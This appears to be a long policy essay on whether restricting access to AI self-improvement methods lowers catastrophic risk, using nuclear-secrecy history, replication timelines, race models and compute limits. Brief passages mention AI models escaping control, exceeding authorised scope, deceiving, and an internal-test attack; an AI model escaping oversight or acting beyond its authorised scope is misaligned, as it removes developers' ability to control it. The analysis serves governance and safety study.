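The Nth Country Experiment tested this. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began it in spring 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third joined later and one left. They had to avoid all classified information and could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that a facial expression could not reveal anything.

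They had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. One of them recalled a veteran weapons designer telling them that the bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The experiment is good evidence that keeping a design secret won't delay a small, skilled team by more than a few years once the underlying science is public. The physicists pointed out that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb was possible and could read 20 years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

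The experiment doesn't show that just anyone could do the same. All three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the designer who oversaw them doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded. They never had to build the bomb. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. AI developers have to run experiments too, but they can try many ideas on a small model with a few rented processors, which is much easier than arranging a nuclear test.

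### What documents leave out

Producing a design on paper is easier than making a working weapon. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that much of what weapons designers know is tacit, meaning that they can't fully write it down. A country that has only the documents must therefore do something closer to reinventing the weapon than copying it.

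The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos shows how much work can remain after the physics is known. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff less than three years after its founders drew up the first plans. Much of their work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

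The Soviet bomb is a more direct test of how much documents help an outsider. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists tried to copy it with Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, see missing know-how as an important reason for the delays.

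It wasn't the only reason, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede other limits to their argument. People running later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, some of the know-how can be learned in civilian nuclear power, and there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon.

Building a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, a barrier that software doesn't have. The Nth Country design took three physicists, but making the plutonium would have taken a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million at the time, and then several hundred staff and $10 million a year. The National Security Archive still considers access to such materials the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. A self-improvement method, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy,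 and working code contains much of the practical detail that a written description leaves out. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is computing power, which is sold openly, and developers need less of it each year for the same result. The delay achieved by nuclear secrecy is therefore probably an overestimate of how long AI methods would stay secret.

### How quickly AI developers have copied each other

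OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and at first released only a small version, because it feared misuse. It also withheld the training data and training code. But its paper described the model's design and explained how OpenAI had collected the data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a copy of the full-size model. They gathered similar data, adapted the code of another published model, and used about $50,000 worth of computing. Their copy did about as well as the original on most of the tests they tried.

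Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had announced his own copy of GPT-2 in June. OpenAI and others persuaded him not to release it, and it turned out to be weaker than the original. His restraint made little difference, because one other team's release was enough to make a copy public. OpenAI released the full model in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The method behind GPT-2 was hardly secret, so the six months mostly measure how long outsiders took to gather data and computing power. OpenAI's o1 is a better test of how long rediscovery takes. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, it explained that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. It also reported that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. But it didn't publish the training method,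 and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1, with its weights and a description of the method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek had a head start because it had published its own reinforcement learning technique in February 2024. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have been purely a rediscovery.

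How good R1 was depends on the test. DeepSeek reported that it slightly outscored the finished version of o1 on a hard mathematics competition, 79.8% to 79.2%. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that R1's exam results overstated its ability. On a broader index from the research organisation Epoch AI, even an improved version of R1 from May 2025 scored 139.6, slightly below the 140.6 of the o1 that OpenAI had released the previous December.

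AlphaEvolve is the closest of these cases to self-improving AI. Google DeepMind announced it on 14 May 2025. It has language models propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google used it to speed up part of the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. DeepMind published a paper explaining the main components but did not release the code.

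About a week later, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. It came within 0.1% of AlphaEvolve's result on one of DeepMind's showcase problems, fitting 26 circles inside a square while making them as large as possible. In September, Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying only about 150 programs. Success at packing circles doesn't show that either system could have improved Google's training software, which outsiders can't try to improve without access to it.

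| Advance | What outsiders knew | Time from announcement to first strong copy | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Model design and how to gather the data | 6 months | Similar on most tests |
| o1 (2024) | The general approach, and that it worked | 4 months | Similar in mathematics, weaker overall |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Main components, but no code | About a week | Similar on a showcase problem, otherwise unknown |

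Outsiders have also built tools for automated AI research without waiting for frontier companies to describe theirs. Chen and colleagues found 139 papers on such research, about three quarters of them from 2026. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published a small program called autoresearch, in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the changes that help. Frontier companies haven't published the systems they use for the same purpose, so outsiders can't tell how far behind the public tools are or when the companies reached the same stage.

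### Counting from first use

These gaps are measured from when a developer announced an advance, but for an access policy the delay starts when the developer first used it. When DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, it said that one of the system's discoveries, a better way of assigning jobs to machines, had been running in Google's data centres for over a year. Outsiders copied the method within about a week of hearing how it worked, but they were still more than a year behind in using it.

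Something similar may be true of o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on a reasoning project called Q*, and later that this project had become the one behind o1. If those reports are right, DeepSeek's delay was at least 14 months instead of four. Fourteen months is still less than half the average wait of 2.8 years that the leaky restriction in the earlier example needs.

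The known cases are also a biased sample. We can measure a delay only after someone else has reproduced the method and the original developer has revealed that it had the method first. A method that a company has kept secret for five years wouldn't appear in the table. The true average delay could therefore be much longer than these cases suggest, particularly for techniques that never produce a visible product.

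Companies could collect better evidence without publishing their methods. Each could write dated descriptions of its techniques and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each description with an independent body, so that it could later prove what it knew and when. This would update Szilard's plan to have journals hold dated papers. When another developer published the same technique, the company could reveal its description and the length of the delay. If outsiders have a constant chance per month of finding each method, an average delay of 2.8 years would leave half the methods unknown to them after almost two years. If they found half within six months, the average delay would be under nine months.

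### How far behind open-weight models are

Until somebody collects such records, the best regular measurements compare open-weight models with the leading companies' closed models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. In its data up to October 2025, open models were behind by an average of three months, or about seven points. In its update, dated 29 May 2026 in *Open-weight models*, the gap since January was four months and eight points.

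To calculate such a lag, one finds when a closed model first reached an open model's score. For example, in Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

This differs from the time open models would need to catch up with the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, gives an example from June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model was nine points ahead. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap it found to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

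The measured lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. If so, a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. But for private tests, testers often run open models through outside providers, who may serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI itself found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

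A lag in capability is only a rough proxy for the delay in acquiring a method, because a developer can reach the same score in other ways. Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4 with Llama 3.1-405B, and by Epoch AI's estimates it used nearly twice as much training compute, which may have made up for weaker methods. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 outscored Meta's model with less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek probably had the more efficient methods, although Meta appeared well ahead on scores in mid-2024. Distillation can also shorten the capability lag without revealing the method.

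The measured lag also responds slowly if a leader discovers something important. Suppose open models are four months behind, everyone is progressing at the same speed, and a secret method then doubles the leader's speed. The lag stays the same for the next four months, because the open models are still passing levels that the leader reached at its old speed. A year after the discovery, the lag has grown to eight months. The gap in points gives an earlier warning, because it starts to grow immediately and has doubled by the fourth month.

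METR estimates that Anthropic doubled its pace of progress after October 2025, so this concern is more than theoretical. If all the leading closed models had sped up that much in October while open models kept their old pace, an initial lag of three months would have grown to an average of about four between January and May 2026. Epoch AI did find an increase from three months to about four, but a one-month change could easily be noise, and Epoch AI had also revised several models' scores in the meantime.

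Finally, the lag is for the companies that build the best open models, such as Moonshot and Z.ai. A small group can download those models as soon as they appear, so its lag in capability is about the same, but it may be years behind in knowing how to train one.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose every outsider gets a method four months after its discoverers. If nothing else changes in those four months, outsiders will be just as likely to fail when they get it, so the delay postpones the risk without lowering it. In the earlier example, the overall risk would still reach 46%.

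A delay lowers the risk if people learn how to control such systems in the meantime. Suppose better safety knowledge halves f_L, the chance that an outsider's attempt ends in catastrophe, every two years. After a delay of *t* years,

f_L(*t*) = f_L(0) × (1/2)^(*t*/2)

A four-month delay multiplies f_L by (1/2)^(1/6), or about 0.89, and a three-year delay multiplies it by about 0.35. Starting from 20%, f_L would fall to 17.8% with the four-month delay and to 7.1% with the three-year delay. If experts fail 5% of the time, the overall risk would be 43% with the four-month delay and 29% with the three-year delay, compared with 46% with no delay. A three-year delay would therefore reduce the risk almost as much as the leaky restriction, which reduced it to 28% by preventing most outsiders' attempts.

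Nobody has measured how fast f_L falls, and the value of a delay depends heavily on it.

| Time for f_L to halve | Reduction from a 4-month delay | From a 1-year delay | From a 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 years | 11% | 29% | 65% |
| 5 years | 5% | 13% | 34% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that every outsider waits equally long. In practice, some would find the method early, when f_L is still high. If outsiders have a constant chance per month of finding it and wait three years on average, f_L will have fallen by an average of only about 51% when they find it, instead of 65%.

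The average wait may also be much shorter than the time any one developer would need. Suppose nine developers are looking for a method independently, and each would take three years on average. The first will succeed after four months on average. If that developer favours openness and publishes the method, as DeepSeek did with R1, the delay ends for everyone. The French physicists ended Szilard's plan in much the same way in 1939.

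If outsiders waited four months on average for the method, about 95% of them would have it within a year. The restriction would lower their chance of making a capable attempt in that year only from 10% to 9.5%, and the overall risk by about one percentage point. Nearly all the benefit of such a short delay would have to come from what people learn during it.

Four months is long enough to learn something useful. OpenAI, for example, seems to have become much quicker at detecting escapes between July and September 2026. But faster detection lowers f_L only if outsiders gain it too. If OpenAI kept its monitoring as secret as its training methods, outsiders would be no safer when they rediscovered those methods.

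During the delay, hardware would also get cheaper and AI assistants would get better, so more outsiders would be able to make a capable attempt. If each outsider's chance of making one rose from 10% to just over 11% in those four months, that increase would cancel the 11% reduction in f_L.

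## Effects on the developers who keep access

So far, f_E, the chance that an expert developer causes a catastrophe, has mostly stayed fixed while restriction lowered the number of outsiders who try. But restriction also affects the experts. They might slow down and check their work if fewer rivals are close behind, though they might also miss more of their own mistakes because fewer people can see that work. In the earlier example with 5% experts, the leaky restriction no longer reduces catastrophic risk once f_E rises above about 11.5%.

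### What a lead could buy

A developer that is well ahead can pause to look for faults without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that this time is far more useful now than in 2023, when models could barely deceive or act in the world and there was little to study. Current models show many of the faults that developers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

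Real leads are shorter than that. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose safety work halves f_E every two years, the rate assumed earlier for outsiders. A year spent entirely on safety would lower f_E from 5% to about 3.5%, but three months would lower it only to about 4.6%. A developer that spends its whole lead on safety work also has no lead left when it starts on the next model.

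It is also unclear how developers should use the extra time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried in October to list the conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so widely because people had different outcomes in mind. If he is right, developers would spend part of any lead working out what to check.

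### How Anthropic has used its lead

Anthropic has held back several times when it could have moved faster.

| When | What Anthropic held back | Competition at the time | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Its first Claude chatbot | OpenAI had not yet launched ChatGPT | At least three months |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for tests on biological weapons | Rivals were rushing out models | Almost a week |
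| February to June 2026 | Claude Mythos | A lead of several months, by Amodei's account | About four months |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Rivals a few months behind at most | At least six weeks |

The shortest delay came when competition was fiercest, which fits the idea that a lead lets developers be more cautious. But four cases are too few to establish that, and the short delay in 2025 has another explanation. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), tests showed that the model was less dangerous than staff had feared, so there was no reason to keep waiting.

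Holding back a model also doesn't always prevent a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Amodei kept Claude private in 2022 partly to avoid starting one. ChatGPT's release started one anyway about three months later. The first three delays were also delays to releases, and a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so a delayed release may slow its customers more than it slows the company.

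Anthropic's written policy became less demanding over this period. Anthropic had originally pledged not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new version, the company would pause development for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under this policy, a restriction that kept rivals well behind would make a pause more likely. The change also shows that voluntary caution is unreliable in a close race.

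The delay in November is the most relevant case because it affected the building of a model. Anthropic postponed pretraining until January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

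Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October about one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

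Six weeks is a considerable part of a lead of a few months, but small compared with Anthropic's acceleration. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated, would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. Anthropic seems to be using some of its lead for safety and most of it to advance further.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that staying ahead helps Anthropic improve the whole industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still have some of this influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic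 is leading others into both a race to adopt responsible practices and a race to develop AI faster, and that its own safety standards are still far too low to justify the tradeoff.

### How close rivals wear down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a race model to show why a lead might matter. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

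A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The extra danger counts against the team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and loss balance, at

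*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so bears the cost of its own recklessness less often.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it has to move fast enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake it. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

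The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and maximum enmity.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 10), the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins in a field of five.

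Frontier companies know a lot about each other's models, so their situation is probably closest to the case with public capabilities. In that case, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Keeping methods from outsiders who are far behind would not change that gap, so it would not improve the leader's safety. To widen the gap, the frontier companies would have to withhold methods from each other, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report may have done.

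However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and in an example with five teams, trust lowers the risk more than secrecy does. When the teams' capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67%. Halving the enmity between teams lowers it to 45%, while hiding every team's capability lowers it only to 60%.

The percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or μ. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested that developers would have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope is a decent example. But the need for a working product gives a company a reason to fix faults that customers would notice, and it may do little about a fault that appears only when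 AI is training its successor.

### Deciding whether to start

The teams in that model never consider staying out of the race, but Conitzer analyses two rival developers who each choose whether to start self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to each of them. If the damage adds up when both start, starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever its rival does.

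| Expected damage from each start (*r*) | What each developer does | Result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Starts | Gains 1/2 |
| 3/4 | Starts | Loses 1/2 |
| 3/2 | Doesn't start | Neither gains nor loses |

The middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer does better by starting, but both would be better off if neither started. This happens whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

The risks might not add together. For example, if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, a second start adds no danger. With *r* at 3/2, a developer whose rival holds back loses 1/2 by starting, so it should hold back too. If the rival has already started, the developer loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by starting, so it should start too.

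Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one does, the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people would get into this situation mostly out of habit, and that AI companies may be doing so because they are used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. If a second start adds a fraction *k* of the first one's damage, a developer that would hold back if it were the only one still joins in whenever *k* × *r* is less than 1. At *r* = 3/2, it joins in for any *k* below two thirds.

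Restriction could help here because fewer developers would have to hold back together. If each independently had a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, there would be an 81% chance that all four experts kept to it, but only a 29% chance that all 24 developers in the earlier example did. The experts would still have to agree, though. Even a developer with no rivals has reason to start if *r* is 3/4, because it gains 1/4 and ignores the damage to everyone else.

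If a leader slows down, its rivals may also speed up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which this happens under some conditions. By the newspaper's account, believing that catastrophe would be very harmful stops the follower from sprinting in that model, but losing its supply of chips does not. This is an argument for publishing evidence of danger even while withholding methods, because rivals have less reason to slow down if the leader keeps both secret.

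### Work that nobody outside can see

Secrecy can raise f_E more directly. A company that wants to protect its methods has a reason not to sell its best models, because customers could distill them or use them for AI development. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which summarises the group's work on internal use, describes further incentives to keep models internal. A company can use them in place of scarce researchers and speed up its own development, out of sight of regulators and competitors. The most advanced systems might then be used only inside the companies that built them.

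Testing a model just before release would come too late to prevent harm from its use inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such testing to car crash tests, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A self-improvement loop could go wrong before there are any customers. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came from an internal test.

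Losing outside scrutiny could remove most of the restriction's benefit. Suppose a developer's staff catch 80% of dangerous faults and outsiders catch half of the rest. One fault in ten then gets through, compared with one in five without the outsiders. If f_E rises in proportion, from 5% to 10%, the overall risk under the leaky restriction rises from about 28% to about 42%. The risk with no restriction was 46%, so the restriction would reduce it by about 4 percentage points instead of 18.

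A company could avoid much of this by letting a few trusted outsiders see everything. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Thezvi writes that evaluators are not getting the full access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. So the secrecy meant to keep methods from careless developers also limits the people best placed to catch the experts' mistakes. Whether f_E rises depends largely on how companies resolve this conflict between secrecy and outside review.

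### Control by a few as a catastrophe

A developer could keep perfect control of its AI and still cause a lasting catastrophe by using it to take power. If the AI did most of the research, and nobody else could get the methods, the developer's lead might keep growing until no company or government could resist it. The developer would also need fewer staff, so fewer people could refuse to take part or warn the public. As used so far, f_E counts only failures of control, so it leaves out this risk.

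The earlier example can show how large this danger would have to be to matter. Suppose restriction adds a probability *p* that somebody gains lasting, unaccountable power, and that this is independent of the other risks. The leaky restriction stops being worthwhile when

1 − *p* = (0.98 / 0.994)^20 ≈ 0.75

so *p* is about 25%. The figure is the same whether experts fail 5% or 20% of the time, because their failure rate appears on both sides and cancels. If the restriction also raised f_E, a smaller *p* would be enough.

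For now, 25% looks high, because several companies are within months of each other and open-weight models follow not far behind. Those small gaps also make it hard to keep restricted methods from outsiders. A policy that kept outsiders away for years would do more to prevent careless attempts, but also more to let a leader's power grow unchecked.

Restriction could instead prevent a worse concentration of power, if the developers it excludes work for an authoritarian state. Amodei gives this as one reason not to stop AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom. But he objects to the industry policing itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. A company's good intentions wouldn't fully answer this objection, because its leaders and interests can change.

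### Barring the leader instead

Jeremy Howard proposed barring the leading company from using its best model for frontier work while everyone else keeps access. In the thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote, "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," and added that the restriction would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want self-improvement to slow down, but he argues that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should start by restraining itself.

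The frontier would still advance. The leader could keep working with its staff, hardware and older models, and the others could use the top model to build a better one. Any developer that did so would become the new leader and be subject to the rule, which would no longer apply to the old leader.

Suppose company A has a capability score of 100 and company B has 96. Each gains one point a month without the top model's help and two points with it. Under Howard's rule, A gains one point a month and B gains two, so they are level at 104 after four months. After that they keep overtaking each other, so each is barred from using the top model about half the time, and the frontier advances about 1.5 points a month. It reaches 116 at the end of the first year, compared with 124 if both had used the top model throughout.

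In this example, the rule slows the frontier by a third over the year and removes A's lead. The rule would slow the frontier much less in a crowded field. With five companies level with each other, only one is barred at any moment, and the frontier moves at 1.8 points a month, 10% slower than with no rule.

Sharing the top model could also speed up the whole field. In Burtsev's model, suppose there are only two companies, and each gain at either one leads to a further 0.7 of a gain there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they multiply each gain by 1.1, so the gains keep growing. Under Howard's rule, the leading company's gains would contribute less to its own further progress and more to everyone else's, so the rule could either speed up or slow down the field overall.

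The rule would also give careless developers the best available assistant, so more of them could make a capable attempt at self-improving AI. That would raise the overall risk unless slower progress at the frontier offset it. Howard's proposal is much better at preventing one company from gaining a large lead than at keeping self-improving AI away from unsafe developers.

Anthropic has adopted a small part of the idea. According to Mathur, it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. If a model stayed the company's best for four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 11% of that time, and Anthropic could continue the research with older models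 during the wait.

A full version of Howard's rule would be even harder to check. It applies to the laboratory with the top-ranked model, but outsiders can't rank a model they don't know exists. A company could avoid the rule by keeping its best model secret and using it only for its own research, which is the behaviour that most needs outside scrutiny. To work, the rule would have to cover unreleased models, and someone other than the developer would need a way to find them.

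## Rules and computing limits that bind every developer

Keeping methods from outsiders lowers *a*, the chance that an outsider makes a capable attempt at self-improving AI, but it leaves the experts' failure rate, f_E, unchanged or raises it. A rule that applied to everyone could also make each attempt safer, lowering both f_E and f_L, the failure rate of outsiders' attempts.

Suppose such a rule left *a* at 10% but cut both failure rates by 30%. In the example with 5% experts, the overall risk would fall from 46% to 35%, which is still higher than the 28% under the leaky restriction. With 20% experts, the rule would cut the risk from 73% to 59%, which is lower than under the leaky restriction (64%) and the same as under a perfect one. The case for rules that also cover experts is therefore stronger when the experts are more dangerous.

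| Measure | Outsiders' attempts (*a*) | Outsiders' failure rate (f_L) | Experts' failure rate (f_E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding methods | Fewer | Little change | Same or higher |
| Limit on computing power | Fewer | Lower, if smaller systems do less harm | Lower, for the same reason |
| Waiting period for new models | Later | Lower, if the rule covers outsiders | Lower |
| Embedded evaluators and staff audits | Little change | Lower, if the rule covers outsiders | Lower |
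| Legal ban on the research | Fewer | Perhaps higher, in secret projects | Perhaps higher in secret, but fewer experts try |

### Chips are easier to count than ideas

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover models like those developers were already training when the team wrote the draft.

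Runs of that size need thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips also need buildings and a lot of electricity. MIRI's team thinks a data centre with 100,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. The team isn't sure about 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

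The draft would nevertheless prohibit anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect almost no hobbyists. That many chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors could not count training techniques the way they can count chips.

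### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A limit on computing power gets weaker as developers learn to use that power more efficiently. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a task that needs *C* units of computing power today will need *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement therefore falls from 100 units to 10 in 1 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about three, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and got higher estimates than earlier work. A rough check in its appendix gave estimates from two to 400, with a median of about ten. That range includes the highest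 figures in the debate, 16 to 60.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a 100-unit task needs 10 units | What a fixed limit allows after two years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 9 times as much |
| 6 times | 15 months | 36 times |
| 16 times | 10 months | 256 times |
| 60 times | Just under 7 months | 3,600 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with no more than 10^24 FLOP about 15 months after its release. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify*. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result almost fourfold a year.

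A fixed limit on computing power would still slow frontier AI development considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this makes effective computing power grow about 15-fold a year. If computing power were frozen, only the threefold efficiency gain would remain.

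The rates in the table may also be misleading for the small, hidden projects that worry regulators most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes that efficiency improves equally at every scale. Ho's 2024 figures imply a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the paper finds that the gain could be as little as 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. That is about 1.35 times a year, and at that rate the computing needed for a task would take nearly eight years to fall from 100 units to 10. Runs of 10^16 FLOP are a million times smaller than the draft's monitoring threshold, so the rate that matters for the treaty probably lies between these two estimates.

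The same paper attributes 72% of the gains it measured at 2023 scale (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Genewein and colleagues instead credit mostly small improvements. If the paper is right, a computing limit might work well for years and then become much less effective when somebody finds another improvement as large as the transformer. A few secrets would also matter far more than the rest.

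Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes giving an international agency that power. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the draft's 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip after about two and a half years. MIRI's team accepts that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. It doubts that anyone could monitor them all and thinks nobody should.

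### Why secrecy and computing limits need each other

A computing limit prevents an outsider with old methods from compensating by buying more hardware. Suppose a task takes 100 units of computing with the best current methods, the law allows 30, and efficiency triples each year. A developer with the best methods can do the task legally after about 13 months, while an outsider whose methods are a year behind has to wait about 25 months. Without the limit, the outsider could buy 300 units and start immediately.

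Secrecy, in turn, makes the limit last longer, because every technique that spreads lets more developers do dangerous work legally. Neither measure lasts long without the other. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that keeping today's methods secure would delay a secret project at first but would give no lasting assurance that it hadn't advanced, because its researchers could make their own discoveries.

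Secrecy does make the computing limit harder to update. The agency has to lower the limit as algorithms improve, so it needs to know how fast they are improving. The companies that know best treat that information as a trade secret, and they would at least have to share it with the agency.

A training limit also does not cover the computing power that developers use for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers a cap on all the computing power a company spends on AI research and development. That would apply directly to the self-improvement loop, but an inspector would have to distinguish research from customer use on the same chips.

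### A waiting period for new models

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that no company should let AI models build their successors with no human involved, which he thinks they may soon be able to do. He accepts the routine help that models already give with AI research.

To draw a line between the two, he suggests that the law impose a waiting period on any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, no company could use the model to make future models more capable. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

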